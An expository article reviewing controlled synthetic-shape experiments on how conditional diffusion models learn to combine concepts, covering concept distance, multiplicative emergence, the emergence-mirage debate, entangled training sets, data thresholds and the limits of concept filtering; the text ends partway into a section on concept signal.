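# Controlled synthetic studies of how diffusion models learn to combine concepts

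## Conditional diffusion models and the test of unseen combinations

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a written prompt guides this process. People often ask these systems for things that probably no training photograph shows, such as a chair shaped like an avocado. The systems sometimes succeed, but at other times they fail on requests that look no harder. Since 2023, researchers have studied this inconsistency by training small diffusion models on artificial pictures of simple shapes, because they can then know exactly which images the model was trained on.

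In these studies, a concept is a property of an image that can vary independently of the others, such as shape, color or size. Red and blue are values of the concept color. A combination, such as a small blue triangle, fixes a value for every concept under study. The experimenters leave some combinations out of the training images but include each of their values in other combinations. A model that generates the held-out combinations correctly shows compositional generalization.

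### How the model learns and draws

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that the later experiments adopt with small changes. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, an array of independent random numbers as large as the image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the index $t$ runs from 1 to $T$, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and a schedule that reduces the image to about 0.6 percent of its original strength by the last step, so $x_T$ is effectively noise.

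In a conditional model each image also comes with a conditioning vector $c$, the numbers or labels that state which concept values the image contains. One training step draws an image with its $c$, a random $t$ and fresh noise, forms $x_t$, and hands $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ to the network $\epsilon_\theta$, whose output is a guess at the noise. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the squared error of that guess:

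$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,c),\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Many different images could produce the same noisy image once noise is added, so no network can recover $\epsilon$ exactly. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all the training pairs that fit $x_t$ and $c$.

To generate a picture, start from pure noise $x_T$, choose $c$, and repeat the following step from $t = T$ down to $t = 1$:

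$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor by which $\bar\alpha$ shrinks at step $t$, $z$ is new Gaussian noise, and $\sigma_t$ scales that noise. Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little new noise.

Much of the theory speaks of the score instead of the predicted noise. The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid c)$: the direction in which a small change to $x_t$ makes it most quickly more probable. The two quantities differ only by a factor. For a known $x_0$ the noisy image has a Gaussian distribution, whose log-density has the gradient $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Averaging over the images that could have produced $x_t$ gives

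$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t \mid c) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t, c]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Removing predicted noise therefore moves a sample toward more likely images. Ho and colleagues compared their sampling loop to Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts toward higher probability. Earlier work had trained networks to estimate the score directly, and Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, use "diffusion models" for both approaches.

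Most of these experiments use a U-Net or a diffusion transformer to make the predictions. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the image in several stages and then enlarges it again, with direct links between stages of equal size to preserve fine detail. A diffusion transformer splits the image into small patches and uses attention to pass information between all of them.

The conditioning vector replaces the text prompt. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used tuples of zeros and ones, with 000 for a large red circle. They avoided text because a text-to-image model can fail on a new combination when its language component blurs the concepts together before the image network receives them. A tuple rules out that explanation. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026)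 that the choice can matter a good deal. Their model drew 96.8 percent of unseen in-between sizes correctly when given a circle's radius as a number, but only 13.3 percent when given a sentence encoded by the pretrained text encoder CLIP, though accuracy on the trained sizes stayed perfect. That was a single training run, but the gap is large.

### Three cells trained, the fourth requested

The loss averages over the conditioning vectors that occur in training. If $c$ describes a held-out combination, it appears in no term of the loss, so training does not directly constrain the network's output for $c$. That output depends on how the weights learned from other combinations generalize to $c$. The smallest experiment that can test this needs two shapes and two colors.

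| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | trained, $c=(0,0)$ | trained, $c=(0,1)$ |
| Triangle | trained, $c=(1,0)$ | held out, $c=(1,1)$ |

The three trained cells are the fewest that make the test meaningful. Red circles and red triangles differ only in shape, which ties the first number to shape, and red circles and blue circles likewise tie the second number to color. With only blue circles and red triangles, the training data would give no evidence about which number controls color, because both numbers change together. After training on all three cells, the experimenter requests $(1,1)$. A blue triangle is a success, while a red triangle or a blue circle means that the model has fallen back on a neighboring combination from its training set.

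Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, ran almost exactly this experiment with color and size. They trained a model on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. There were 2,048 training images of each combination, each 32 pixels on a side with the circle at a random position. In an earlier study, Okawa and colleagues used three concepts with two values each, which gives eight combinations, and trained on four of them in their basic setup. A bigger grid lets the experimenter vary the concept distance, the number of concepts in which a requested combination differs from the nearest trained one. In the two-by-two grid, this distance can only be one.

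Calling the blue triangle the right answer assumes that shape and color vary independently. The training data do not establish this, because they are also consistent with a world in which triangles are always red. The experimenter knows that the two vary independently from having written the program that draws the shapes. The test measures whether the model tends to generalize as if they do.

A request for an unseen value is a different test. Sethi and colleagues trained one model on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. Asking it for a radius of 12.5 tests interpolation, an unseen value inside the training range; asking for 25 tests extrapolation, a value outside it. The blue triangle requires neither, because the model has drawn blue things and triangles before and only their pairing is new. Extrapolation requires the model to continue a rule past the last example of it.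 For labels such as circle and triangle the distinction between inside and outside has no meaning, as nothing orders them. (Sethi and colleagues apply the word "interpolation" to held-out combinations too, so their tables need careful reading.)

Experimenters can mix up the two tests by accident. If they train on a small random share of a large grid, some values may never appear in training, and a request that uses one of them tests a new value instead of a new pairing. Sethi and colleagues avoided this by adding a combination for each missing value. With four shapes and eight colors, their nominal quarter of the grid contained 11 of the 32 combinations instead of 8.

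### Why researchers draw their own pictures

Large text-to-image models are poor subjects for this test because it is hard to show that a combination appears nowhere in their training images. Searching the captions is not enough, because a photograph may have a blue triangle in the background that its caption doesn't mention. Okawa and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced lizards and goldfish in novel colors, but when they asked for recolored pandas, it changed the lighting or the background instead. They suggest that the model had probably never seen pandas in different colors, which is plausible but very hard to check in a training set scraped from the web. Sethi and colleagues similarly complain that a high score on the standard text-to-image benchmarks doesn't show whether a model generalized or retrieved familiar patterns.

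A second difficulty is that photographs vary in many ways at once. If blue objects in a collection are also rarer, smaller and more often outdoors than red ones, a model's failure on blue objects could be due to their color, rarity, size or setting. With a program that draws shapes, an experimenter can change one of these factors, hold the rest fixed, and attribute a change in the result to that factor. Training on such drawings also takes little enough compute to repeat from scratch many times, with different combinations withheld.

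Controlling the data this closely makes it less realistic. Okawa and colleagues trained on 5,000 pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one object on a blank background and a label that is never wrong. They compare their approach to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, since both produce hypotheses that must then be tested in the more complex system, in this case large models. That seems the right way to read the whole literature. A synthetic experiment can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect in a small model, but not how much of a commercial image generator's behavior the same cause explains.

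The test of unseen combinations predates its use on diffusion models. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) borrowed the method from cognitive psychology and applied it to the two leading image generators of the time. These were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress and reconstruct images. They asked whether a model trained on red spheres, yellow spheres and red cubes would produce yellow cubes. Because the models could not be given a specific combination to generate, the researchers checked which combinations appeared in random samples. After training on 10 or 20 combinations, the models reproduced almost exactly those, while about 100 were enough for many new ones to appear. Neither larger networks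 nor more images per combination changed this. Zhao and colleagues noted that new combinations are not always desirable, since some objects come in only a few colors. In 2023 Okawa and colleagues applied the test to diffusion models. They added a conditioning vector, which let them test whether a model could produce a combination on request, and took measurements throughout training to see when it gained that ability. Park and colleagues extended that work in 2024, and by 2026 Sethi and colleagues were running such tests on diffusion transformers.

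### Scoring the generated images

These experiments produce thousands of images, too many to judge by eye, so researchers score them in two ways. The first uses probes, which are classifiers that predict a concept's value from an image or, in other experiments, from the network's internal activations. Okawa and colleagues trained separate linear classifiers for shape, color and size. They generated 50 images per combination and counted an image as correct only if all three classifiers returned the requested values.

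Their probes classified every image in a test set of rendered shapes correctly, but they may be less reliable on generated images. Each probe has two possible outputs and none for "neither", so the shape probe labels even a gray smear from early in training as a circle or a triangle, and random guessing would get all three attributes right for one image in eight. Both Okawa and colleagues and Park and colleagues describe training their probes on the diffusion model's own training data. If those data contain no small blue circles, the probes also have to generalize to a held-out combination, and their mistakes would look like the generator's. Okawa and colleagues found that the probes' outputs agreed with averaged pictures of the generated images, which is some reassurance for shapes this simple. The errors are larger on photographs. In a follow-up with celebrity faces, their classifiers reached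 96 percent accuracy on gender, 86 on smiling and 95 on hair color. If those errors were independent, a flawless generator would be scored as correct on all three attributes only about 78 percent of the time.

The alternative is to measure the image by a fixed rule. Zhao and colleagues measured a disk's size by counting the pixels that differ from the white background, and its position by averaging those pixels' coordinates. Sethi and colleagues separated the object from the background by brightness, computed its radius from its area, and accepted the image if the overlap between the drawn and requested disks was at least 90 percent of the area they cover together. They classified the object's color as the nearest of eight reference colors.

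Such rules need no training set and anyone can inspect them, but they fail when a picture breaks their assumptions. The brightness rule stopped working once Sethi and colleagues added textured backgrounds, so they replaced it with one based on color saturation. The choice of cutoff also matters. The 90 percent rule allows an error of about 5 percent in the radius, which is a full pixel for a disk of radius 20 but less than a sixth of a pixel for one of radius 3. In their test of shape together with count, models trained on most of the grid got the shape right in only 10 percent of images of held-out combinations. Most of those images contained touching objects, which the rule treats as one. The merged outline matches no permitted shape, so the low score reflects errors of spacing as well as shape.

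Sethi and colleagues checked their rules on pictures that the program had rendered correctly, and in the main experiments every rule accepted all of them. This check doesn't show whether the rules also reject bad images. A muddy brown disk, for example, still has a nearest color among the eight, so it could be accepted as that color.

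## The order in which unseen combinations of shape, color and size become possible

Okawa and colleagues tracked when, during training, a small diffusion model could first draw each of the eight combinations of shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). After every epoch, or full pass through the training images, they had the model generate all eight, including the four held out of training.

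### The cube of combinations

To describe how new a request is, the researchers arranged the combinations in a concept graph, where an edge connects any two combinations that differ in exactly one concept. Two concepts with two values each form a square, and three form a cube. One edge of the cube leads from the large red circle to the large blue circle, and another leads from the large red circle to the small red circle. Concept distance is the number of edges on the shortest path from the requested combination to a trained one. It depends on the training set as well as on the requested picture, so adding small blue circles to the training data would reduce the distance of the small blue triangle from 2 to 1.

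The four trained combinations were the large red circle and its three neighbors on the cube.

| Concept distance | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 (trained) | large red circle, large red triangle, large blue circle, small red circle |
| 1 | large blue triangle, small red triangle, small blue circle |
| 2 | small blue triangle |

This layout extends the three-cell design of the two-by-two grid by one concept. "Blue", "triangle" and "small" each occur in only one trained combination, and no training image has two of them together. Every request at distance 1 contains two of these rarer values, and the small blue triangle contains all three. Because concept distance rises with the number of rarer values, this layout alone can't show which of them makes a combination hard.

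### What the model could draw, and when

By the fourth epoch the model produced roughly the right shapes and sizes, but until about the tenth it drew almost everything in red. It mastered the trained combinations first. Around epoch 20 it began to use blue for the held-out combinations at distance 1. It learned the small blue triangle last, with accuracy staying low until around epoch 40 and then rising abruptly. *Exploring Diffusion Models on a Synthetic Task*, the researchers' short web account of the experiment, reports a final accuracy of 100 percent for both distances.

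The model learned to draw small blue triangles after more passes through the same 5,000 images, none of which contained one. Anyone who had stopped training as soon as the trained combinations looked right would have concluded that the model could not draw them.

According to the web account, though not the paper, the probes learned from both the trained and the held-out combinations. If that is right, the late jump can't be explained by probes misjudging a held-out combination, such as a small blue triangle, because they had never seen it.

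Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment without the network's global attention, the component that passes information between distant parts of the image, and the pattern stayed much the same. They also added a fourth concept, a white or black background, which makes 16 combinations and allows distances up to 3. Accuracy again rose first at distance 1, then at distance 2, then at distance 3. The order also held on photographs of celebrity faces, with one exception.

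Distance predicts the order in which a model learns combinations, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will learn all of them. In another variation, the researchers mirrored the layout of the four trained combinations, which swaps the roles of two values but leaves the distances unchanged. With one mirrored layout, the model learned all eight combinations. With another, it drew triangles when asked for small circles, which the researchers describe as a bias toward triangles among small objects. Distance alone can't explain the different results, since both layouts had the same distances.

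The conditions were also generous in that the model saw half of all possible combinations. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that such dense coverage, common to single-object experiments of this kind, is unrepresentative of real-world settings. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) later examined whether other kinds of image generator behave in the same way.

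### Multiplying the parts

Okawa and colleagues explain the late jump by noting that an image is correct only if its shape, size and color are all correct. Suppose that a model asked for a small blue triangle gets the shape right in 90 percent of its images, the size in 90 percent and the color in 10 percent. If the errors are independent, only about 8 percent of the images are right in all three respects (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081), even though the average of the three accuracies is 63 percent.

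When the researchers plotted both measures for the small blue triangle, the average climbed fairly smoothly, while the share of fully correct images stayed low and then rose sharply. They call the smooth curve deceptive because it suggests steady progress toward a picture the model still can't draw. They call the effect multiplicative emergence, where "emergence" means that an ability appears quickly after a long absence.

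They also hypothesize that the same mechanism partly explains the sudden gains that other researchers had reported in large neural networks as size and computing power increase. This goes well beyond the experiment, which followed one small network over training time and did not vary its size.

### A toy model of the delay

A simple calculation illustrates the hypothesis. Suppose a combination requires $n$ separate abilities. At each training step, the model acquires each missing ability with probability $p$, independently of the others, and it never loses an ability again. A given ability is still missing after $t$ steps with probability $(1-p)^t$, so the model has acquired it with probability $1-(1-p)^t$. Because the abilities are independent, the probability that the model has all of them is the product of $n$ such terms:

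$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

To find out when the model can probably draw the combination, choose a threshold $P^*$ and solve for $t$. Taking the $n$-th root gives $1-(1-p)^t = (P^*)^{1/n}$, and rearranging and taking logarithms gives the critical time

$$t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\left(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\right)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. With $p = 0.05$ and a threshold of 0.9, a single ability takes 45 steps, two take 58 and three take 66. The second ability thus adds 13 steps and the third only 8.

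The critical time grows so slowly because the model works on all the abilities at once. When $n$ is large, $1-(P^*)^{1/n}$ is close to $\log(1/P^*)/n$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$t^* \approx \frac{\log n - \log\log(1/P^*)}{-\log(1-p)}$$

which increases with the logarithm of $n$. Put differently, the expected number of missing abilities is $n(1-p)^t$. Doubling $n$ doubles this number, but with $p = 0.05$ it halves again every 13.5 steps, so a task with twice as many parts takes only 13 or 14 steps longer. Even 20 abilities need only 103 steps. Okawa and colleagues take this to imply that a model which keeps learning basic abilities will gain an explosion of new combinations, since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the time needed to master them.

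They also write that the curves become much sharper as $n$ increases and closely resemble the diffusion model's curves. The formula supports the claim about sharpness only in a limited sense. The table below gives the steps at which $P$ passes 10 percent and 90 percent, again for $p = 0.05$.

| Abilities needed ($n$) | Step at which $P$ passes 10% | Step at which $P$ passes 90% | Steps between |
|---|---|---|---|
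| 1 | 3 | 45 | 42 |
| 2 | 8 | 58 | 50 |
| 3 | 13 | 66 | 53 |
| 20 | 44 | 103 | 59 |

In the toy model, the learning curve for a combination that needs more abilities stays flat for longer at the start, and its rise also takes slightly longer. The curve is steeper only on a logarithmic time axis, where what matters is the ratio between times. Reaching 90 percent takes 15 times as long as reaching 10 percent when one ability is needed, but only about 5 times as long when three are needed. The toy model therefore explains why a combination appears late, but not why it appears abruptly on a linear axis of training steps.

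The curves are also less comparable than they look. In the toy model, $P$ is a probability over many hypothetical training runs, and in any one run the model either has all its abilities or lacks at least one. The measured curve shows the share of 50 images that one model got right.

The spacing between the times doesn't match the experiment either. With a threshold of 0.9, three abilities take less than 15 percent longer than two, and two take about 30 percent longer than one. Changing $p$ scales all the times together, so these ratios stay the same apart from rounding. In the experiment, the model began to draw the small blue triangle in blue around epoch 40, twice as late as the combinations at distance 1.

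### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

A critic could say that the sudden emergence comes from counting only fully correct images, since a product can stay near zero while each of its factors improves steadily. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this argument about language models, whose abilities at tasks such as arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly once the models reached a certain size.

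Their explanation starts from the probability $q$ that a model gets a single token (a small piece of text, such as a digit) right. If errors are roughly independent, the model gets all $L$ tokens of an answer right with probability of about $q^L$. For a five-digit answer, raising $q$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises this probability from 8 percent to 33 and then 77 percent. Steady progress on single digits can therefore look like a sudden gain in arithmetic ability.

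They tested this on the GPT-3 family of language models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size. The improvement became smooth when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change, which gives partial credit. They also created jumps on purpose in image networks. For instance, they trained networks to classify handwritten characters and counted a success only if the network classified every character in a set correctly, which made a gradual improvement look like an emergent ability.

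Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the product distorts an underlying smooth improvement. Okawa and colleagues use the same mathematics but regard the average as the distorted measure.

The usual defense of the stricter measure is that it tracks what people want from the system. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23, where partial credit for answering 37 instead of 38 would be of little use. Similarly, someone who asks for a small blue triangle has no use for a small red one, even if its shape and size are right. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak accepts that a different measure can remove many apparent jumps in performance,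 but denies that all of them are mirages, because many real tasks succeed only if every step does.

Partial credit can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that on multiple-choice questions, a smooth score can improve even when the model gets no better at telling right options from wrong ones. Similarly, in the cube, a model that always draws small red triangles when asked for small blue ones gets two of the three concepts right, so its average accuracy is 67 percent even though it cannot do the task.

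The reply justifies the measure, because the model did go from unusable to usable on this request within a short stretch of training. But it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the network. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of sudden gains were products of the analysis, not that models can never gain abilities suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of gains in language models as contested.

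The synthetic experiment is useful in this dispute because its probes measure each concept separately. Wei argues that a smooth substitute measure would matter a great deal if it could predict when the strict measure will jump. In the cube, the accuracies for shape and size could not have predicted the jump, because they were high long before the model got the color right and drew a small blue triangle.

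Two features of the scoring could still make the change look more sudden than it was. With 50 images per combination, the lowest possible score above zero is 2 percent. A model that gets one image in 200 right would score zero in about 78 percent of such tests, so the scoring could easily miss a slow start. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem in language models. With more test questions, even the smaller models performed above chance. The two-way color probe would also register a sudden switch even if the triangles changed gradually from red through purple to blue. Measuring hue continuously on many more images would show how much of the jump remains.

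### One slow concept

The separate probes also show that color accuracy limited all the held-out blue combinations, while shape accuracy limited the small red triangle. When two of the three accuracies are already near 100 percent, the product of all three is nearly equal to the remaining one. The combined score for the small blue triangle therefore rose sharply mainly because its color accuracy did, and multiplying the accuracies had little effect. The average looked smoother because the change in color accuracy could move it by at most a third of its range.

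A rule that set the combined accuracy equal to that of the weakest concept would fit such data almost as well as multiplying the concepts' accuracies. An experiment would need several concepts at middling accuracy at the same time to distinguish the two rules. For example, with three independent concepts at 70 percent each, multiplying gives 34 percent, while the weakest-concept rule gives 70 percent.

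Okawa and colleagues connect the late appearance of blue with red being the majority color in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation if the four trained combinations had equal numbers of images, because circles would then also outnumber triangles three to one, and large objects would outnumber small ones by the same ratio. Park and colleagues later linked the order in which a model learns concepts to how strongly each concept changes the image.

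The toy model gives every ability the same $p$, so no concept is slower to learn than the others. If $p$ is lowered to 0.01 for color but stays at 0.05 for shape and size, the probability of having all three abilities reaches 0.9 after 230 steps. Color alone takes just as long, so the number of abilities now has almost no effect on the time.

This repair creates a new difficulty. If the model acquired color once, as a single ability, every blue combination would become possible at about the same time. In the experiment, the model could draw large blue circles first, blue combinations at distance 1 around epoch 20, and the small blue triangle only around epoch 40. Learning to draw blue in one combination did not immediately allow the model to draw it in the others, which contradicts the toy model's assumption that abilities are independent.

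A possible reason is that every small object and every triangle in the training images was red. A network could have learned to treat both "small" and "triangle" as weak evidence for red. It would then have to overcome one such association to generate a small blue circle or a large blue triangle, but two to generate a small blue triangle.

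## Rare and entangled concepts in the training data

In the cube experiment, blue was rare and entangled with other values because the only blue objects in training were large circles. Okawa and colleagues tested both problems further by varying how many training images showed a combination, and then which combinations were included.

### How many images a value needs

In one experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300. The set contained no other blue images. The model learned to change an object's color once the set included about ten of these images, which would be 0.2 percent of the set if it kept its usual size of 5,000.

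The curve was different for large red triangles, the only triangles in the training data. Adding a few had little effect, and the model learned to change shape only after their number passed a clear threshold. With no triangles at all, the experiment instead tests whether the model can draw a shape it has never seen.

For both color and shape, held-out combinations needed more training images than combinations seen in training. This makes sense because a model can draw a large blue circle by nearly copying one of its ten examples, but to draw a small blue triangle, it has to separate the color from the large circles it appeared in. The researchers conclude that as the number of images grows, models first memorize and later generalize.

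Such a threshold is hard to interpret because adding images of blue circles increases the number of different examples, their share of the training set and the number of times the model is trained on one. Longer training increases only the last of these. If the time needed to learn a value were inversely proportional to its share of the training set, doubling the training time would halve the threshold.

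Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) independently found a threshold too, but at a different point. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, they used 54,000 pictures of two overlapping shapes, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". They made one value rare at a time, for example red for the shape behind, while keeping the size of the training set roughly constant. Averaged over four training runs, accuracy fell slowly as the value became rarer, then sharply once it appeared in less than about 1 percent of the images. The threshold was about the same for color and shape. Even when red was rare for the shape behind, it was common for the shape in front, so the model could still learn the color from those images.

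They found a similar drop at about 1 percent when they made hats rare in a set of 16,000 celebrity photographs. One percent is 540 of the shape pictures but only 160 of the faces, which suggests that the share matters more than the number of images. But the shape models trained for 70 epochs and the face models for 400, so at the threshold the shape models had been shown the rare value about 38,000 times and the face models about 64,000 times. The share fits the two results best, but they don't rule out an effect of total exposure. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* varied dataset size and imbalance together and found that size and scene complexity mattered more than imbalance.

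The most direct test of whether longer training helps comes from language models. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the text or less, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended training to 16 times its original length, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times. Larger models started learning the biographies at lower percentages.

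Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. To minimize its average error, a small model should use its capacity on the web text until the biographies are common enough to be worth storing. This explanation may not apply to the shape experiments, because hundreds of thousands of biographies can fill a small network, while the color blue takes up very little room. However, Gu and colleagues also found a similar threshold when the rare material taught a rule for calculating the slope of a line. Given their results, it is risky to assume that a threshold will stay the same in a bigger model, or that longer training will always lower it.

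### When one number can mean two things

To study entanglement, Okawa and colleagues changed one of the four trained combinations, replacing the small red circle with the small blue triangle. In the table below, the three numbers stand for shape, size and color, in that order. (The paper labels its combinations inconsistently and describes 001 as a small blue circle in several places, but the reported errors fit only this order.)

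When asked for a small red circle or a small blue circle, the model trained on the new set drew a small triangle. It failed even though the new set looks easier than the earlier one. The set still contains every value, blue and triangles each appear in two combinations instead of one, and all four held-out combinations are at distance 1.

The reason becomes clear when one works out what each number could mean. The large red circle and the large red triangle differ only in the first number, so that number must affect shape. The large red circle and the large blue circle differ only in the third, which must affect color. But the second number is 1 only for the small blue triangle, and no other trained combination differs from that one in size alone. The number could therefore mean "small", or it could mean "small and triangular". Two rules for choosing the shape fit all the training images:

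| Vector | Requested picture | Triangle if the first number is 1 | Triangle if the first or second number is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle (trained) | circle | circle |
| 100 | large red triangle (trained) | triangle | triangle |
| 001 | large blue circle (trained) | circle | circle |
| 111 | small blue triangle (trained) | triangle | triangle |
| 010 | small red circle (held out) | circle | triangle |
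| 011 | small blue circle (held out) | circle | triangle |

The rule in the last column produces exactly the errors the researchers saw. For the other two held-out combinations, the large blue triangle and the small red triangle, both rules give a triangle. A person would probably choose the simpler rule, assuming that each number controls one property. The training loss contains no such assumption, and a network can fit the training images equally well with either rule.

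Ambiguity alone doesn't produce the failure, though. Okawa and colleagues also tested two mirrored versions of this layout and two of the original, for six layouts in all. In three of them, the model drew triangles instead of both small circles. Presumably neither small circle was in the training set there, so every small object the model had seen was a triangle. In the three successful layouts, the small objects in training appear to have been circles. Those images were just as consistent with a rule that small objects are always circles, but the model didn't learn that rule. The experiments don't explain why this network was biased toward triangles.

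The same four combinations can lead a model to either rule, depending partly on the size of its starting weights. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, repeated the entangled experiment with smaller random starting weights, and the model drew circles where it had previously drawn triangles. They had expected this from experiments with arithmetic, in which they trained transformers to apply two operations in a row, such as adding 5 and then subtracting 2, and held out 2 of the 16 possible pairs. Models with small initial weights tended to learn the individual operations and could handle the held-out pairs. Models with larger ones tended to learn each trained pair as a single unit or memorize examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that small initial weights favor simpler solutions.

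Okawa and colleagues tried to repair the faulty model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on a changed set of images. They made three attempts, adding a different held-out combination each time.

- **Large blue triangles:** the model still drew triangles instead of small circles, even at the learning rate of the original training. The table suggests why. Both rules give a triangle for this combination, so the new images did not contradict the faulty rule.
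- **Small red circles, or small blue circles:** either addition contradicts the faulty rule directly. But what the model learned from the new images overwrote what it had known before, including the shape and color of the large blue triangle.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is generally not enough to teach a model new abilities. That is a broad conclusion from three attempts, one of which had little chance of working. Forgetting during fine-tuning also tends to depend on how many of the old images remain in the fine-tuning data.

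Counterexamples seem to work better when they are present from the start. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained models on pictures in which the rear shape was blue if and only if it was a circle. The models then failed to separate the color from the shape when prompted. New models quickly got better at drawing blue triangles and squares at the rear as the researchers added pictures of them to the training data. They also tended to improve at drawing rear circles in other colors, although the added pictures contained none. Similarly, when all the men in a set of face pictures wore hats and none of the women did, adding men without hats also helped the models draw women with hats.

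### The same test on photographs of faces

Okawa and colleagues repeated the cube experiment on 15,000 celebrity photographs, reduced to 48 by 48 pixels. The three concepts were gender, smiling and hair color, which was black or blond according to the main text and black or brown according to the appendix. Accuracy mostly rose in the expected order, first for held-out combinations at distance 1 and later for the one at distance 2, although some combinations did not reach full accuracy in the training time available.

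Contrary to the pattern, the model learned one held-out combination at distance 1 before it learned the trained combinations. The researchers attribute this to an excess of women in the training data. If the faces followed the layout of the original cube, this was the only combination at distance 1 that showed women, which supports their explanation. Their explanation also implies that a common value can outweigh the disadvantage of a new pairing.

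The model learned to draw men later than women, and the delay grew with concept distance. As with blue in the cube, the choice of trained combinations can't fully explain the delay, since that choice would have made smiling and hair color as unbalanced as gender.

Okawa and colleagues advise developers to keep training after a model appears to have converged, so that it can learn to draw underrepresented groups. This is reasonable if the model just learns those groups more slowly. The biography experiments suggest that longer training could fail for very rare groups, in which case adding images of them would be safer.

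### Can an imperfect filter keep a concept out?

Developers sometimes remove images of a sensitive subject from the training data so that the model can't learn to draw it. In a very large dataset, some will almost certainly remain. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the model might still never learn the concept if too few remain to reach the critical threshold.

To use this idea, a developer would have to know the threshold for a large model. The color experiment could be read as showing a threshold of ten images or of 0.2 percent, which is two million images in a dataset of a billion. The experiment doesn't show which number, if either, would carry over to a dataset of that size. The shape threshold has the same problem, and the results on model size add another reason for doubt.

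The cube experiment also counts against the suggestion, because the model learned to draw small blue triangles without a single example. A model can therefore still learn to produce an unwanted combination after a filter has removed only that combination from the training data. Removing one of the component concepts altogether would be more effective, but the model would also lose many harmless uses of that concept.

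Moreover, the threshold describes how often a model succeeds with an ordinary prompt. A model that rarely succeeds may still be capable, since a user can try more than once. Other methods may also work where prompts fail. When Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed every picture with a square in front from the training data, prompts for such pictures failed completely. The researchers still got the requested picture more than half the time by adding a suitable vector to the encoded prompt. This was a favorable case, since squares remained common behind other shapes and the researchers had used images of the target to find the vector.

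Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on text-to-image models in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They concluded that current methods give limited protection when a model's weights are private and none when they are public, because fine-tuning can restore a concept even if filtering removed every example of it. The failed fine-tuning of the small shape model is therefore no reason to expect that a model will remain unable to generate a concept missing from its original training data.

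## How a concept's visibility in the image sets the speed of learning

In the cube experiment, the model learned to use blue last, although blue was apparently no rarer in the training images than triangles or small objects. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed that a model learns a concept faster when that concept changes the image more. They tested this on their two-by-two grid of color and size, with small blue circles held out of training. The other three combinations had equal numbers of images, so two thirds of the circles were red and two thirds were large. Because color and size were equally unbalanced, the imbalance could not explain any difference in how fast the model learned them.

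### Concept space and concept signal

Park and colleagues describe the drawing program as a function $G$ that turns a list of concept values $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ into an image. They assume that the values vary independently and that each image comes from only one list. Concept space is the set of all these lists, with one axis for each concept. For color and size, it is a plane, and the four combinations are the corners of a rectangle.

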